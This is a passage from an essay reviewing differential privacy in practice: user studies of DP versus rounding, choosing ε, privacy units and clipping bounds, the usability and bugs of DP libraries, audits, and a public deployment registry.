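Averaging a page's views over ten days was much harder. With DP, the noise is independent from day to day and partly cancels out, so the margin shrinks by a factor of √10, from about 36 views to about 11. Rounding up always errs in the same direction, so the average could still be almost 100 too high. Only three participants understood both points, and two of them had recently taken or taught statistics. Many of the others thought averaging would add to the uncertainty, and one compared it to compound interest.

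The expected answer for rounding, that the interval stays the same, holds for the range that is certain to contain the true average. An analyst who assumes that the rounding errors are independent and evenly spread could give a narrower 95% interval, but couldn't confirm that assumption from the rounded figures. Participants noticed this problem. Many proposed simulating the noise in the DP data, whose distribution they knew, while only three proposed anything similar for the rounded data.

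Participants also found the last task hard, which was to judge how likely it was that two pages with the same published count had the same true count. If all nearby true counts are equally likely to begin with, the chance is about 1.5% for the DP data and 1% for the rounded data.

They found rounding simpler at first, but most grew more comfortable with DP as they worked. Some still said they would show rounded figures to a general audience, because a DP count, unlike a round number, looks exact.

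Some of them correctly thought that DP gave the stronger privacy protection, but several others took its greater accuracy as a sign that it must be less private. This makes some sense, since a larger ε makes DP more accurate and less private. But the same trade-off doesn't always hold between methods, because rounding can lose a lot of accuracy and still expose individuals.

Some participants also asked why page views needed protection at all. When the researchers gave the example of a Malaysian speaker in Luxembourg, most of these participants quickly saw the danger. A guide for data users should probably include an example like that, although some of the experts had assumed that data users wouldn't care.

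A study of 15 people can show that a misunderstanding exists but not how common it is. Even in a random sample, three successes out of 15 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 48%, and this sample wasn't random, because Triedman and colleagues recruited through LinkedIn, mailing lists and their own contacts. The participants were experienced analysts, so less experienced data users would probably do worse. Their preference for DP also depends on Wikimedia's settings, since a much smaller ε could have made rounding the more accurate choice.

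The setting was also more favorable to DP than most. People who knew the page-view data already distrusted it because of bots and redirects, and one participant said that redirects alone could change the figures by up to 25%. A little extra noise didn't bother them much. Census users had treated their counts as exact, so the calm reception on Wikipedia fits the theory that people's prior beliefs about the data shape how they react to DP. But the stakes were also lower, since page views aren't used to draw electoral districts, as census counts are.

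### Understanding and power

Cummings and Sarathy observe that data subjects usually have the least control over a DP system, and they want communication and "concrete actions" to give data subjects more. The experiments offer some support for this, because people who saw the odds became less willing to share as the protection weakened. A company that published a large ε as odds might therefore lose data and have a reason to lower ε.

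This only works if people can refuse. In the manager experiment, some respondents imagined a compulsory survey, where they could only answer honestly or lie. They were more likely to answer honestly than the others were to take part in an optional survey, and some explained that they would not lie whatever the outcome. Neither group could ask for a smaller ε, so respondents who would not lie could understand the odds and still have no acceptable way to act on them.

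People can also have a say without understanding the mathematics. Wikimedia's staff settled the rounding rules in a public discussion with volunteer developers, but chose the DP settings themselves through experiments. DP offers the stronger guarantee but had less outside input, perhaps because fewer people could discuss it. Better explanations could help more people take part, but only if the organisation also opens the decision to them.

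There is hardly any research on most of the other audiences. *SoK* calls for more work on developers, data users and policymakers. Researchers have watched engineers and data curators use DP software, but *SoK* sorts every sample into members of the public and technical people, with no category for executives, lawyers or policymakers. The officials who banned noise at two US statistical agencies in June 2026 belong to one of these missing groups, and nobody has tested which explanation of DP, if any, would have influenced people in their position.

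## How are the parameters chosen, and do tools, records and audits help?

Cummings and Sarathy find little practical guidance for curators on choosing the settings for DP. A curator has to choose a variant of DP, a unit of privacy and a total ε, divide that total among users, and set clipping bounds, which limit the data values that enter a calculation.

### The variant and the unit

Besides pure DP (δ = 0) and (ε, δ)-DP, there are variants such as zero-concentrated, Rényi and Gaussian DP, which measure privacy loss on different scales. The choice of variant can greatly change the reported ε. Suppose an agency publishes 1,000 counts about the same people, each with Laplace noise at ε = 0.1 (a standard deviation of about 14). Under pure DP, the total ε is 100. If the agency tracks the loss with zero-concentrated DP and converts it back to (ε, δ)-DP at a δ of one in a million, the total ε is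 about 22. With Gaussian noise of the same standard deviation, the same accounting gives a total ε of about 14.

For *Practitioners’ Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan (2025) interviewed 16 people who deploy or evaluate DP. One interviewee thought a single pair of ε and δ describes a guarantee badly because it doesn't show the protection at other values of δ, whereas a zero-concentrated guarantee does.

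The unit of privacy may be a single action, everything a person does in a day, or the person's whole history. If the unit is a person's day and ε is 1, someone who is active every day for 30 days can have a total privacy loss of up to 30. The same practitioner warned that such a guarantee eventually becomes "vacuous" against an adversary who watches the data over time. *We Need a Standard* (Dibia, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a data release whose unit was explained so confusingly that even DP researchers thought the guarantee was weaker than claimed, until the people behind the release clarified it.

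### Choosing ε and dividing it

Privacy theorists used to recommend an ε between 0.01 and 1, but Cummings and Sarathy note that some deployments have needed much higher values. With the 1,000 counts, for example, the agency would have to give each count an ε of 0.001 to keep the simple total at 1. The noise in each count would then have a standard deviation of about 1,400, which is tolerable in a national total but too large for village figures.

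Cummings and Sarathy argue that when choosing ε, the curator has to weigh the needs of different groups, the position of the most vulnerable people, moral views about privacy, and needs that change as the system grows, as well as the trade-off between privacy and accuracy. Researchers often treat the choice as a problem of optimising that trade-off, which the paper says is already hard but leaves out these other considerations. The choice is especially hard when one group uses the figures and another would suffer from a leak.

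Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues (2014), in *Differential Privacy: An Economic Method for Choosing Epsilon*, observed that there was "still no rigorous method" for choosing ε. They proposed choosing it so that a study can afford to compensate its participants for the extra risk. This method requires someone to put a price on the harm, and people who can't agree on ε will probably also disagree about the price of an exposed medical record.

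Sampling also affects how much protection a given ε provides. If the data are a simple random sample and nobody knows who is in it, everyone in the wider population gets extra protection, because any given person probably isn't in the data. For a sample of 30,000 from 30 million people, an ε of about 7.4 on the sample is equivalent to an ε of 1 for the population. Someone who has told colleagues about taking part gets only the weaker guarantee of 7.4. Other designs, such as cluster sampling, may add no protection or even weaken the guarantee.

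The curator then has to divide the budget, perhaps between universities with different levels of access, or between a company's own analysts and outside advertisers. Analysts might pool their results, so the curator has to either count each analyst's portion towards one total or assume they won't cooperate. Cummings and Sarathy ask for principled methods of dividing a budget, but do not offer one.

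### Clipping bounds

Suppose a company with 100 employees wants to publish their mean salary at ε = 1, and the number of employees is public. The company first has to limit how much one salary can change the mean, so it sets bounds of 0 and 200,000 and counts any higher salary as 200,000. One person can then change the mean by at most 200,000 ÷ 100 = 2,000. The scale of the Laplace noise is this maximum change divided by ε, so it is also 2,000.

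| Bounds | ε for the query | Scale of the noise | 95% of results fall within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 200,000 | 1 | 2,000 | ±6,000 |
| 0 to 10 million | 1 | 100,000 | ±300,000 |
| 0 to 200,000 | 0.1, one of ten equal queries | 20,000 | ±60,000 |

An upper bound of 10 million makes the result useless, even if nobody earns close to that much. Dividing the budget among ten queries also makes the results much less accurate, because 100 people is a small group for this purpose. With 10,000 employees, every figure in the last two columns would be a hundred times smaller.

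If the company uses its highest actual salary as the upper bound and publishes the bound so that data users can work out the noise, it also publishes somebody's salary. Keeping the bound secret doesn't solve the problem. Say one director earns 1.5 million and nobody else earns more than 150,000. The noise then has a scale of 15,000, and about one time in seven it exceeds 30,000 in either direction. If the director earned only 150,000, the scale would be 1,500, and noise that large would occur about once in 500 million releases. An adversary who knows the other salaries and sees a mean that far off can be almost certain that the director earns far more than anyone else. Under differential privacy with ε = 1, no result should be more than 2.7 times as likely in one case as in the other.

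A bound that is too low biases the mean. If ten of the 100 employees earn 300,000, a bound of 200,000 cuts 100,000 from each of their salaries and lowers the mean by 10,000, five times the scale of the noise. A bound of 100,000 would halve the noise but at least double this bias. Data users can't correct for the bias because its size depends on salaries they can't see.

Cummings and Sarathy mention two ways to find sensible bounds. The company can look at public data on similar salaries, or it can use part of its privacy budget to run a noisy search for the range. If it runs the search, it must also decide how much of the budget to use.

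### Working with data one can't see

Analysts normally find a variable's range by looking at the data. Cummings and Sarathy cite an estimate that cleaning, editing and preparing data make up over 80% of data analysis. Under DP, analysts often can't see the records, and every query uses up part of a finite privacy budget. Some tasks adapt well to DP, such as roughly estimating a variable's distribution. Searching for miscoded outliers is harder because DP hides that kind of individual record.

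Curators can usually see the data, but the choices they base on it may leak information. *Overlook* (2020), a paper about a charting tool that lets curators preview charts before release, acknowledges this leak and leaves the remedy to future work. Cummings and Sarathy recommend detailed codebooks, which list each variable's meaning, range and categories, so that analysts don't have to spend ε to learn them.

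Sarathy, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Look at the Data!*, watched nine social scientists and ten data archive administrators try this with DP Creator, a prototype that some of the researchers had helped to design. The participants, all new to DP, understood the idea of a budget but often not the other settings. One analyst, who had worked with similar data for a month, couldn't tell whether a variable ran from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100, set the upper bound too high and got an unreadable histogram. Another learned that the counts in a histogram could be off by about 300, but didn't know whether the dataset had a thousand records or ten million.

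A third participant chose a wide range for income because income seemed more sensitive than age. Sarathy and colleagues treat this as a misconception, since the range doesn't change ε. The participant was right that a wider range adds noise and so hides ordinary incomes better. But a narrow range with a smaller ε would have added the same noise and used less of the privacy budget.

Many participants worried that a wrong choice would expose someone and that they would get the blame. They were more hopeful about using DP to give the public access to summary figures than about using it to explore data or replicate studies.

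### Code libraries

Programmers can use open-source libraries that add the noise for them. In *Evaluating the Usability of Differential Privacy Tools with Data Practitioners*, Ngong, Stenger and colleagues (2024) gave 24 people, half of them experienced with DP, an hour to calculate a count, a sum and a mean from made-up data on restaurant visits. Six people used each of the four libraries, with a total ε of 1.2.

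| Library | Times participants got stuck | Times they recovered | Usability score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPrivLib | 31 | 27 | 64 |
| Tumult Analytics | 43 | 38 | 58 |
| PipelineDP | 54 | 38 | 55 |
| OpenDP | 79 | 22 | 38 |

All six DiffPrivLib users finished every task, and they rated their library highest. But all six set the bounds wrongly for the sum and the mean, which broke the DP guarantee, and the library gave no warning. An organisation that chose a library by user satisfaction would have picked the one whose users unknowingly broke the guarantee. Nobody using OpenDP finished any task after the count, but every answer that people completed with OpenDP or Tumult Analytics was correct. The one-hour limit probably made OpenDP look worse than it would to someone with a week to learn it.

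In *Visualizing Privacy-Utility Trade-Offs in Differentially Private Data Releases*, Nanayakkara, Bater and colleagues (2022) built a different kind of tool, an interface called ViP that helps users choose ε by redrawing the expected accuracy and disclosure risk as they adjust it. ViP leaves the choice of value to the user. In a test with 16 researchers who had little or no background in DP, participants were better at judging where a noisy result would probably fall and at comparing confidence intervals with and without noise when they used ViP than when they used a control version. Charts based on the real data can use up some of the privacy budget.

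These studies are small, and *SoK*, the 2025 review, found no study of DP tools with more than 30 participants. Small studies can still reveal design faults, since a mistake that all six users make is probably due more to the library than to the users.

### Bugs

Careful users can still get a false guarantee if the library has errors. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that runs a program on a dataset and records its noisy outputs. It then runs the program on a neighbouring dataset and forces the noisy outputs to be the same. If the program now takes a different path, private data must have influenced a step that should not depend on them. The test also measures how much the values change between the two runs before noise is added. If the noise is set on the assumption that one person can change a value by at most 1, and the value changes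 by 2, the noise is too small.

They report 13 violations across 12 open-source libraries. In a talk that June, Fitzsimons (2026), one of the co-authors, counted 13 bugs in 11 libraries. Several of the bugs involve the same settings that confuse users:

- dpmm took the range of each variable from the private data, the same mistake as using the top salary.
- DiffPrivLib's linear regression calculated part of its noise from the lower bound alone, so a lower bound of zero could remove that noise.
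- SmartNoise cleaned the data for one calculation and then used the uncleaned version.
- MOSTLY AI's engine could spend ε twice on a column and report it once.

The list mixes serious and minor problems. Opacus, a library for training machine-learning models, leaked the size of the dataset, which matters mainly when the dataset is small. An error in SmartNoise's budget tracking overstated the privacy loss, which needlessly reduced accuracy but did not put anyone's privacy at risk. But Cebere and colleagues stopped at the first bug they found in each algorithm, so there may be more.

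They found no violations in the parts of OpenDP, PipelineDP and Google's library that they tested, and they recommend using OpenDP or Tumult Analytics where possible. They did not test Tumult Analytics, because their method doesn't yet cover software that runs across many machines. One of them, Damien Desfontaines, also co-wrote the paper that introduced Tumult Analytics. Ngong's participants found OpenDP the hardest library to use, so for an organisation with little time, better documentation for it might do more for privacy than another new algorithm.

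### Audits and recourse

Data users can't check a release by looking at it. If a clinic with 40 infected patients publishes 25, the error might come from correct noise at ε = 0.1 or from a bug. Cummings and Sarathy suggest mathematical proofs of privacy and zero-knowledge proofs, which let a curator show, without revealing the data, that it ran a stated program. Cebere and colleagues point out that zero-knowledge proofs can show that the curator ran the program, but not that the program provides the promised privacy. An auditor would therefore also need access to the code and to any choices the curator made after looking at the data.

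It is also unclear who would do the audits. Participants at the 2024 workshop that Abdu and colleagues summarise agreed that robust audits were necessary but did not settle whether private firms, a regulator or transparency rules should provide them.

Cummings and Sarathy also ask what data subjects can do if a deployment goes wrong, and they leave the answer to lawyers and computer scientists working together. This is difficult partly because an organisation can't recall figures that others have copied, and a person whose insurer seems to know too much can rarely show which release was responsible. Finding a bug years later would prove that the promised protection was missing, but it wouldn't show who had been harmed.

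### The registry

Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan (2019), in *Differential Privacy in Practice*, proposed a public "epsilon registry" after interviews with people from seven organisations. Each organisation would list the ways its system loses privacy, the unit of privacy, the variant of DP, the ε for each piece of data, how quickly that ε gets used up, and how much loss it allows before it retires the data. It would also have to justify these choices. Organisations could learn from each other, and outsiders could shame those with weak guarantees. Cummings and Sarathy want the documentation to also include rejected alternatives, known risks, acceptable uses of the results and consultation with the people affected.

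For years the nearest substitute for a registry was Ted's blog post *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, which collected whatever parameters organisations had published. A working registry opened in September 2025, and NIST has proposed hosting it. *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Altman, Ayalde and colleagues, 2025), a NIST draft that Cummings co-wrote, sets out the plan.

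Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan built a prototype for their interviews and filled it with 21 real deployments. Each deployment has a card with one of three levels of detail. The lowest level requires only basic facts such as the curator, purpose and year. The middle level adds ε and the unit, and the highest adds the reasons for the choices. Ten of the cards reached the highest level.

The 16 practitioners used the cards sensibly. Most judged ε together with the unit, and several asked whether a deployment was useful to society or needed DP at all. Some wanted information about accuracy, without which they couldn't tell whether a small ε had made the figures worthless. When planning a new deployment, the practitioners copied settings from similar ones, but some judged similarity by the dataset's size and others by its subject. Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan (2025) report in *Launching the Differential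 Privacy Deployments Registry* that the practitioners also feared popular but poor choices would become the standard.

The researchers filled in the cards themselves from public documents, so the study doesn't show whether organisations would fill them in. The practitioners expected some organisations to hold back because of the work involved and the risk of attracting regulators' attention. An organisation with an embarrassing ε has the most reason to stay out, or to register at the lowest level, where ε isn't required. The registry could therefore make typical practice look better than it is, and the pressure that Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan hoped for would fall mainly on organisations that are already fairly open.

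### Does anyone say which ε to choose?

Near and Darais, with two colleagues, completed NIST's guidelines, SP 800-226, in March 2025. The final version has more precise wording than the 2023 draft and comes with flow charts and sample code that show the effect of different amounts of noise. It helps buyers question vendors' claims. But one of the four, Gary Howarth, said in NIST's announcement that there is "no simple answer" to balancing privacy and usefulness, and that an organisation must work out the balance each time it applies DP.

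Experts haven't settled on standard values either. In 2024, Dibia and colleagues interviewed 12 of them about a privacy label for DP, modelled on food labels. The experts largely agreed that the label should state ε, δ and the unit of privacy, but they had limited agreement on the normal range for some of the parameters. A DP label would therefore have no equivalent of the recommended daily limit that shoppers can use to judge the salt in a soup.

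DP Creator is the exception, because it suggests an ε. A curator picks a security level for the data, and for information that could cause "material harm" the tool sets ε to 1 and δ to one in a million. Sarathy and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's designers chose these values and that no consensus supports them. One participant would have accepted the defaults anyway, "not being a specialist". Many curators would probably do the same, so the people who write the software may end up choosing ε.

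A default ε of 1 is at least a cautious starting point, and a registry can show a curator what others have done. But an ε copied from another deployment means the same thing only if the unit of privacy, the variant of differential privacy and the number of releases match.
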